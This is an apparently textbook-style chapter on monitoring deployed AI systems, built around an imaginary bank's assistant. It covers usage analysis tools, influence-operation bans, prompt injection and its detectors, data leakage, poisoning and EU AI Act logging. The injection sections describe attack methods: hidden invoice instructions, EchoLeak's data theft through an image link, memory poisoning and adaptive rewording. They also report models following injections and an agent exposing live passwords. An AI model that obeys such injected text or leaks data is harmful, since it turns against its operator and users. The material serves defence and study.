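The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. In the suicide row, the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the 0.07% into roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies 800 million weekly users. With that many users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

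These figures are very uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges. It calls them initial estimates that may change materially, and explains that to detect enough of the real cases it has to tolerate some false positives. The post does not give the detectors' recall or false positive rate. Applying the correction for judge errors shows how much they matter. If a detector with 80% recall flags 0.15% of users, the true share depends on its false positive rate:

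| False positive rate | Estimated true share | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.0 million |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.5 million |

A false positive rate of 0.15% would produce the whole figure even if no case were real. That is unlikely, since suicidal thoughts are common in any large population, but the possibility means the estimates are better read as orders of magnitude. Counting every user with at least one flagged message makes false positives more likely, because a person who sends 50 messages a week has 50 chances of being wrongly flagged.

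The last column of OpenAI's figures compares the updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version. It gives only relative changes, so readers can't tell how often poor responses still occur. OpenAI also reports absolute scores from automated tests on conversations it chose for their difficulty. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI says it used language models to grade the mental-health tests for this release. Clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

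All of these results measure whether the model followed OpenAI's guides, not what happened to users. OpenAI had earlier said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. In October it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, though even these are short compared with months of nightly reassurance. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change.

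### Clio and its successors

Classifiers detect only the categories of use that someone has already defined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) presents a system of the same name, which Anthropic built to discover uses that nobody expected. The system groups large numbers of conversations by topic so that staff can study the groups without reading the conversations.

A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. A customer's message about hiding a credit-card debt from her husband might become "user asks how to keep a debt private". Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A second model writes a title and description for each remaining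 cluster, also with instructions to leave out private details, and a further check removes any description that still contains them. Analysts see the clusters and their sizes, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so the bank could process a day's traffic for the price of a few hours of staff time. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

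Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The researchers had a language model score how worrying each conversation was and looked for clusters where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit material. This is a good way to find over-refusal, but it treats the language model's scores as ground truth, so it misses any error that the model shares with the classifiers.

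Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse because one case doesn't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (August 2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations and saw only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people delegated consequential tasks, defined as those that affect others or are hard to undo. This matters for safety monitoring because bad advice does more damage in such tasks.

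The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the originals. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. The bank could reduce this problem by asking a few hundred customers for permission to read their conversations and checking the categories against them.

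Google's version adds a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. For any possible output, the guarantee has the form

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ,

and the same holds with the two swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about one record from the output. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including a given conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Clio offers no such guarantee, because Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply one to free-text descriptions. Urania gets round this by building its summaries from keywords that it selects under the privacy rule.

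By November 2026 Google had applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains that the researchers could not view individual images or conversations.

### Misuse across accounts

Some misuse consists entirely of requests that would be acceptable alone. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Simple text matching would have missed several of the networks Clio found, because their messages were similar in meaning but worded differently.

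On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" (OpenAI, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators of Dark Clark ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently believed in the work, and used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

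The Iranian operators made up seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under these invented names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social-media comments, which few people seem to have noticed.

Editing an article or writing to an editor is an ordinary use of a chatbot. The requests were suspicious because of the pattern around them, such as one operator using several invented authors. The operators' office work was also revealing. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the people running the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes comparable signs in another case: invented personas, requests for code to automate logins on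 several platforms, and internal work reports.

Such cases show that account-level monitoring can find coordinated misuse, but they don't show what share it finds. The earliest article by the invented journalists dates from July 2025, so that operation ran for over a year before the announcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that some operators use several AI models. When they do, each company sees only part of the operation. The number of bans is also a poor measure of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another ban in August 2026, and two more followed in October, but an outsider can't tell whether there were more operations or better detection.

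### The surveillance objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often because they do not want to tell a person. Critics can fairly call it surveillance when a company scans these conversations, whatever its motives. Stored conversations can leak, a court can demand them, and future managers can find new uses for them. People who know they may be watched may also stop asking for help, including those in crisis whom the monitoring is supposed to protect. Tamkin and colleagues list misuse that violates privacy or civil liberties among Clio's risks, and accept that some users may find it invasive.

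The main reply is that such tools study groups rather than individuals. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that this use of Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. Anthropic also limits who can see the results and does not let Clio analyse conversations by location. Having no monitoring would also harm people, because the bank would not learn that its assistant was helping to defraud pensioners.

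Clio's privacy protections are fairly strong when Anthropic uses it for research but much weaker when Anthropic uses it for enforcement. When looking for misuse, Anthropic switches off the rule against small clusters and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to accounts. A few authorised employees can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, which protects innocent users from automatic punishment but requires a person to read what they wrote. Differential privacy does not help here because it hides the individual an investigator needs to identify.

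Even the research use is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations and concluded that Clio's layers of protection are insufficient. (Kairouz also helped develop Urania.) Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In an audit for the 2026 pilot, Imperial College London could not re-identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors assumed too weak an adversary.

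The protection also varies between customers. Anthropic drew the pilot's conversations only from people on individual plans, leaving out business customers' data. For Claude Code, it included only users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

How intrusive monitoring is depends mostly on what the operator keeps and who can read it. A probe that scores a message and stores nothing intrudes far less than a searchable archive, even though the probe processes every word. The bank could store text only for flagged conversations, delete it after a fixed period, keep the reviewers separate from the staff who decide on loans, and tell customers all of this before they type. Each restriction makes some investigations harder. If the bank deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, for example, it can't trace a fraud that took three months to surface.

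## Injection attempts and data leakage, from 2022

In a prompt injection, an attacker's instructions can turn an AI system against its operator or an innocent user. The term dates from 2022. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types malicious instructions into the chat, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document.

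The imaginary bank's assistant is exposed to both. A fraudster can tell it to ignore its refund rules. A fraudster can also send a customer a fake invoice containing a line of white text on a white background, then wait for the customer to upload it and ask whether it is genuine. The customer can't see the hidden line, but the assistant reads it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and written by David C, a technical director there, compares the weakness with an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written website runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the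 text as a command.

A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the invoice as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the invoice as data or train the model to prioritize the bank's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the model still has to infer which text to obey, and a cleverly worded invoice can mislead it. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

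The piece recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. The important question is then how much damage an attacker could do with the assistant's tools. A simple design rule limits that damage, leaving monitoring to deal with the remaining risk. When a model reads text from someone, its powers drop to those of that person. For example, the assistant should have no access to the refund tool while it is reading a stranger's invoice.

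### Three counts of injection

Reports of "attacks" often mix up three different counts.

| Count | What happened | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts seen | Somebody tried to redirect the system | Flagged text in messages or retrieved documents; text that a human reader cannot see; the same wording from many accounts |
| Attempts that changed behaviour | The model did something the attacker wanted | Tool calls with no basis in the user's request; refused or failed tool calls; blocked outbound connections; links the user did not ask for |
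| Attempts that caused loss | Money or data reached the attacker | Fraudulent refunds; completed transfers to unknown addresses; the bank's data appearing elsewhere; customer reports |

Suppose the bank's detector flags 3,000 uploaded documents in a month, and staff confirm injections in 200 of them. In six of those cases, the assistant tried to do something the customer had not requested. The bank's controls stopped five, and the sixth led to a fraudulent refund of £80. A newspaper could report 3,000 attacks or one, depending on whether it counted flagged documents or successful frauds.

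Each count responds to different changes. A more sensitive detector increases the first count even if attackers do nothing new. A more resistant model reduces the second, and a lower limit on refunds reduces the third without affecting the other two. The second count should cover all conversations, not only those with a flagged document, because otherwise it will omit attacks that the bank's detector missed.

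The bank can start with fixed rules to find tool calls that have no basis in the customer's request. For a refund, the rules can check whether the customer asked for one and whether the money is going back to the account that paid. A judge model can assess less clear cases, such as a customer who writes "just sort it out". The hardest attacks to catch this way change one detail of something the customer did want, such as the account number in a genuine payment.

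David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. Ten rejected refunds from one account in an hour would be worth investigating. However, an attacker with access to the same model elsewhere can practise on it without the bank seeing the failed attempts.

Repetition can also inflate the first count. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large set of attacks from security testers may be mostly one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The bank should therefore also count groups of similar attempts.

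### Injections found on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, for thousands of phrases typical of injections. They found 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 as injections. Many of the rest were tutorials, code samples or news articles about prompt injection, so counting phrase matches alone would have given about double the number of confirmed injections. In the crawl itself, about eight pages in a million contained a confirmed injection.

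Nearly 8,900 of these injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by telling them to produce nonsense, and about 4,100 were meant to stop them from reusing personal data or copyrighted text. Only 13 were intended to extract data. Site operators had written most of the injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

Few of the injection attempts worked in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that read a page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when models received the page with its structure intact.

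Google reported similar results in April 2026. It found few attempts at data theft, and those were unsophisticated. However, detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not report the number of detections, so the rise could reflect a small number of websites.

Both searches looked for familiar phrases on public pages. A careful attacker would avoid such phrases, and would probably send the injection to a chosen victim by email, which no web crawl covers. The results are good evidence that crude injections are common and mostly harmless, but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

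Reputable companies also use prompt injections. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. The company had used them to counter abuse. An operator that exempted well-known websites from screening would have missed the prompts.

### Detectors against known attacks

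*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of injection detectors. It uses injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. It pairs each page containing an injection with a clean copy of the same page, so a detector cannot score well merely by learning which topics attackers favour.

The table shows results for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. The recall figures follow from the published accuracy and false positive rates. The last column shows precision, assuming that one page in 1,000 contains an injection.

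| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for the task | 98% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 0.1% |

The general-purpose models raise many false alarms because web pages are full of harmless instructions, such as "click here to continue". The small detector does much better and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But its training data came from the same collection as the test, so it may do worse on the bank's invoices. However, the clean pages were mostly ones that an earlier filter had flagged as suspicious, so ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms.

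Live data also suggest low precision. The browser agent's own classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched suspicious phrases, and three language models then voted on which pages contained a real injection. 58,036 pages passed this vote. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.

Detection also depends on the format of the input. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single text format, and 88% when a flag in any of three formats counted as a detection. GPT-5.4 nano did much worse with screenshots than with text. The bank should test its detector on documents in the form the assistant reads, including scans. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page, most often English on a page in another language. An operator can easily check for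 such a mismatch.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on pages containing injections and separately asked them whether each page contained one. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the separate test. Operators therefore can't treat a good detection score as evidence that an assistant resists injections.

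### Detectors against attackers who adapt

A fixed test set doesn't capture how a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and reword it. Chen and colleagues simulated this process with 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, other language models analyzed the failure and revised the injection.

| Model under attack | Success of the original injection | Success after revision | After revision, for attacks that had to change something |
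|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

The last column covers attacks with goals such as altering a file or sending a message, rather than just distorting an answer. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, these attacks succeeded much less often, which matters for an assistant that can issue refunds. Still, a bank that only replayed old injections would have estimated the risk for GPT-5.5 at one in 200 instead of two in three.

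Claude Sonnet 5's results also depend on what is counted. In the test of ordinary tasks, it both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages. In the simulation, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal on only 2% of tasks. The tests used different samples and judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but part of the gap probably arises because a model can start to follow an injection without achieving the attacker's goal.

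Other tests found the same pattern for added defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on one small model. The best attack's success rate, averaged over those defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks mostly defeated four detectors and two checks based on hidden markers.

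*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held up was a simple check in ordinary program code, which examined each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for checking outputs outside the model, although such a check is much easier to write for a known password than for any information about another customer.

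### How data leaks

A leak does not require an attack.

| Route | Example at the bank | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in answers | The assistant repeats a third person's address from an uploaded letter | Names, addresses or account numbers that do not belong to the user |
| Another customer's data | A software fault shows one customer's balance to another | A mismatch between the account in the answer and the logged-in customer |
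| System instructions | A user gets the assistant to print its system prompt | Phrases from the system prompt in an answer |
| Memorised training data | The model completes a real person's phone number | Personal details that appear in no document the assistant retrieved |
| Staff using outside tools | An employee pastes a customer's file into a public chatbot | Uploads from the bank's network to AI services |
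| Monitoring logs | An intruder downloads stored conversations | Unusual searches or exports; a log database reachable from the internet |

The second route can bypass the model. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in a caching library had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. A classifier applied to the model's answers would not have detected this leak, because the model had not produced the leaked text.

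Leaked system prompts do little damage unless they contain secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default safety settings, all revealed every secret placed in their system prompts. The bank should therefore write its system prompt assuming that customers will eventually read it, and keep passwords elsewhere.

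Memorised data is harder to monitor. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on AI and personal data, suggests watching for unusually confident predictions, which may indicate that a case was in the training data. This is a weak signal because models are also confident about easy cases. The text also recommends privacy audits that simulate attacks, including membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was used for training. If a bank rents its model, only the supplier can compare the model's answers directly with the training data.

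Staff may paste confidential material into an outside AI tool because they find the tool useful. Samsung restricted generative AI tools in 2023 after employees put internal source code into ChatGPT. The bank can log which AI services its computers contact, but this won't cover employees' own phones. Offering staff an approved tool may prevent more leaks than blocking the others.

A system with access to files can also expose secrets by accident. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine review. It instead read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords.

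### Four checks and what they miss

Pattern matching searches text for strings in the same format as sensitive data, such as 16-digit card numbers. Card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the others, so a program can discard about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. Software that recognises names and places can extend the search to personal details without a fixed format. Pattern matching takes little computing power and is fast enough to block an answer before the user sees it. But it misses digits written as words, encoded text and paraphrases such as "she owes a little over two thousand pounds".

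Pattern matching also can't determine who is entitled to the data. The assistant routinely quotes account numbers, nearly always to their owners. The bank gets a far more useful signal by checking whether each account number in an answer belongs to the logged-in customer.

A canary is a unique string whose only purpose is to reveal a leak. The bank can put one in its system prompt and others in fake customer records, then search answers, outbound traffic and the public internet for them. A long random string almost never appears by chance, so nearly every match is a real leak.

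Canaries are good at revealing bulk theft and poor at revealing small leaks. If a share s of the records are fake and a leak exposes n records at random, then

probability of catching the leak = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

If one record in 1,000 were fake, the bank would have a 99% chance of noticing a leak of 5,000 records, a 10% chance with 100 records and a 0.1% chance with one. A canary also fails if the model summarises the fake record and leaves out its marker.

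The Digital Transformation Agency's measures against data loss include access-rights checks, which should limit the assistant to data that the user is authorised to see. The search program should apply these checks before any text reaches the model, because the model may reveal secrets in the text it receives. The checks can fail when the permissions are wrong, for example if someone has shared a salary file with the whole company. They also give no protection when an attacker acts through a user who has legitimate access.

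Outbound traffic controls limit where the system can send data and how much it can send. A list of approved destinations is usually the stronger control, and each connection it blocks is a useful warning sign. A volume limit mostly stops bulk theft. If each customer's details take up 200 bytes, a limit of one megabyte a day still lets out the details of 5,000 customers, and a password takes up only a few bytes.

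### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers steal data through an injection. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the message.

When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the attacker's email together with confidential documents. The instructions then led Copilot to put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically contacted that address to load an image, sending the information to the attacker.

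Several of the checks described above would not have stopped this. The researchers worded the email as if it were written to a person, and it got past Microsoft's injection detector. An access-rights check would have passed because the employee was entitled to read the documents. The outbound request went through a Microsoft service that the browser's security rules allowed. The clearest remaining signal was an external link in the answer that the employee had not asked for.

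Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore belongs in the second count, as a demonstration that an attack could change the system's behaviour and extract data, not in the third. The bank can block this route, however the attacker words the email, by preventing the assistant's answers from automatically loading external content.

### DeepSeek's exposed logs

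In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. Wiz found it within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

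The leak exposed data the company had collected to run its service, and reaching it did not require tricking a model. A monitor that read only prompts and answers would have shown nothing unusual, but a routine scan of the company's own addresses from outside its network could have found the open database.

Logs tend to be more sensitive than the system they describe because they combine many people's conversations in one searchable place. Security monitoring makes them more sensitive still. David C suggests that operators may need to record the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its tool calls, and a log of blocked leaks may contain the data that the filter blocked. The bank can mask account numbers before storage, keep the key for restoring them in a separate system, delete old text and record every search of the logs. It can plant canaries in the logs too. If data still leaks,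 the bank may be legally required to notify regulators and customers.

### Copying a model

An outsider can also steal the model's abilities by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach, so a limit on each account would catch little. Better signals are patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, similar prompt templates, coordinated timing, or requests that systematically cover one skill after another.

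A simple model is much easier to copy. Suppose the bank's loan model returns an exact probability of default, and the log-odds are a weighted sum of 14 inputs plus a constant. An outsider can then calculate the 14 weights and the constant from 15 well-chosen fictitious applications, which is too few for any volume limit to stop. The bank can make copying harder by returning only a decision or a rounded score, and it can look for series of applications that differ in one field at a time.

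### Poisoned data and memory

Poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a system learns from or stores. If a fraudster gets a false fee schedule into the bank's document collection, the assistant will quote it to anyone who asks about fees, and the answers will pass a groundedness check. Warning signs include a document from an unusual author, a new document that the search returns for many questions, and a change in the answers to fixed test questions right after a data update. Fixed questions can miss poison that takes effect only when a rare phrase appears.

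Some assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. An injection that gets into this memory can take effect days later, when the document that carried it is no longer present. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one team did so by poisoning an agent's memory.

The bank should record where each memory came from and be able to delete every memory that came from a given document. Without that record, an investigator who found a strange payment on Thursday would have little chance of connecting it to an invoice uploaded on Monday. The bank can also flag memories that read like instructions ("always send statements to this address") rather than facts about the customer.

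### Advice from security agencies in 2026

Security specialists broadly agree that operators should plan for some injections to succeed. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside. This is consistent with NIST's proof about the limits of guardrails.

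On 1 May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad access. On a strict reading, this rules out an assistant that handles bank accounts. A bank that deploys one anyway could at least require a person to approve any refund above a small amount.

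The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. They advise operators to log tool use in a form that people can read, record every change in an agent's identity or privileges, and keep agents from writing to the logs. They also recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can become very large and repetitive, which makes important entries harder to find.

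In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by an agent that approves purchases, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent's account. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Each log entry should therefore include the account name, the request that led to the action, and the text the agent had just read.

The agencies recommend filters for prompt injection, while David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against any product that claims to stop injection completely. These positions are compatible, because a filter removes many crude attempts with little effort and strict limits on tools reduce the damage from the rest. David C's recommendations follow a baseline standard for AI security from ETSI, a European standards body. They include training developers, many of whom still assume that prompt injection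 has a complete fix.

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that interactions between agents can make it harder to see what is happening and who is responsible. The bank's security team would have to follow a request through every agent that handled it, because each step might look harmless on its own.

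## Audit trails and incident reports, from 2024

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. For some systems, it creates legal duties to keep logs, monitor the system after release, and tell an authority when the system does serious harm, all of which careful operators already did. Several of these duties will not apply until December 2027 or later, but operators still have to design their records earlier because they cannot log decisions retroactively.

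Compliance monitoring tracks whether a system follows its rules and whether there is evidence that it did. Each rule for the imaginary bank's assistant therefore needs two measurements.

| Rule | Is the assistant keeping it? | Can the bank show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that they are talking to an AI | Share of conversations that displayed the notice | The wording of the notice and the time it appeared |
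| An employee approves refunds above £25 | Number of larger refunds without an approval | Who approved each one, and when |
| Only approved versions go live | Conversations handled by a version not on the list | A signed approval for each version |
| Delete conversation texts after six months | Number of older texts still in storage | A log of deletions and of any exceptions |

The first rule in the table is law, and from 2 August 2026 it covers any organisation that has developed a chatbot under its own brand, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

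The bank can measure how complete its records are, as well as how many breaches occur. If 99.7% of the day's 100,000 conversations have a complete record, 300 do not. These gaps tend to cluster where software has failed. If 200 of the 300 come from the day's 1,000 refunds, one refund in five lacks a complete record. It therefore makes sense to track completeness separately for the decisions most likely to be disputed.

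### One audit record

Suppose a customer complains about a £35 overdraft fee, the assistant proposes a refund, and an employee has to approve it. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Model and prompt version | Supplier's model, build 4.2.1; system prompt, version 31 |
| Input reference | Conversation 7F3A-0921, third message; full text in a separate store |
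| Sources | Fee schedule of 1 October 2026, section 4; refund policy, version 9 |
| Output | Proposed a refund of £35; full reply in the same separate store |
| Checks run | Sources support the answer: pass. Account belongs to the customer: pass. Injection detector: 0.02, below the threshold of 0.50 |
| Human decision | Employee 1182 approved the refund at 10:47:30 |
| Retention date | Conversation text: 14 April 2027. Everything else: 14 October 2032 |

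The bank stores the reply because the model might answer differently next time, and the supplier may have retired that version by the time a dispute starts. The sources also need version dates, because a link to "the current fee schedule" will lead to a different document next year.

The record includes checks that passed, so that a later reader can tell a check that found nothing from one that never ran. The record also shows that employee 1182 approved this refund about five minutes after the assistant proposed it. If the same employee were approving 300 refunds an hour, or one every 12 seconds, an auditor could reasonably doubt that the employee was reading them.

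A conversation's record describes what happened, but not why the bank allowed that version of the system to run. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators also need the organisational context, such as design changes after release, documented safeguards and how decisions are approved or escalated. The version number should therefore lead to a second file that lists the tests the version passed and the person who approved it.

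Conversation records are cheap to store. At 20 kilobytes per conversation, a system that handles 100,000 conversations a day produces about 365 gigabytes of records in six months, which fits on one disk. Protecting the records from alteration and deciding when to delete them are harder.

### Linked hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. A good function also makes it infeasible to find a second text with the same hash. To link its records, the bank calculates each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

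hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1).

A toy version starts with 100. For each refund, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in pounds and keeps the last three digits.

| Refund | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 720 | £20 | 720 |
| 2 | £35 | 075 | £85 | 125 |
| 3 | £80 | 605 | £80 | 955 |

Somebody has changed the second refund from £35 to £85. The third refund is unchanged, but its hash is different, so an auditor who wrote down 605 can tell that the log has changed. With this toy function, it is easy to make a change that goes undetected, since a second refund of £1,035 would also give 075. Real functions such as SHA-256 produce 256-bit hashes to prevent this.

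An insider who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every later hash. An ordinary computer can recalculate six months of records, about 18 million hashes, in under a minute. To prevent this, the bank has to regularly give the latest hash to someone the insider can't influence, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service. If it does this every night, the insider can rewrite at most one day's records without contradicting a hash the auditor or service already holds.

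Linked hashes do not show that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the assistant logged the wrong fee schedule, the chain preserves the mistake. The hashes also don't reveal an event that nobody logged, so the bank needs a second source to compare with the audit trail. If the payment system shows 412 refunds and the audit trail shows 409, three are missing from the trail, even though every hash is correct. If the chain is broken, the bank needs access logs to identify who broke it and a backup to restore the original text.

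### Logging and monitoring under the AI Act

The Act's main logging and monitoring duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as one of these, so the duties will matter for the bank's loan model if the bank lends to people in the EU. They will not normally cover the assistant unless the bank starts using it to judge who should get credit.

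The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A loan model's log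 might comply even if it held much less detail than the bank's record.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is too short if a bank wants to compare a loan model's predictions with defaults over twelve months, because it would delete the logs half a year before it learned the outcomes.

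Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority.

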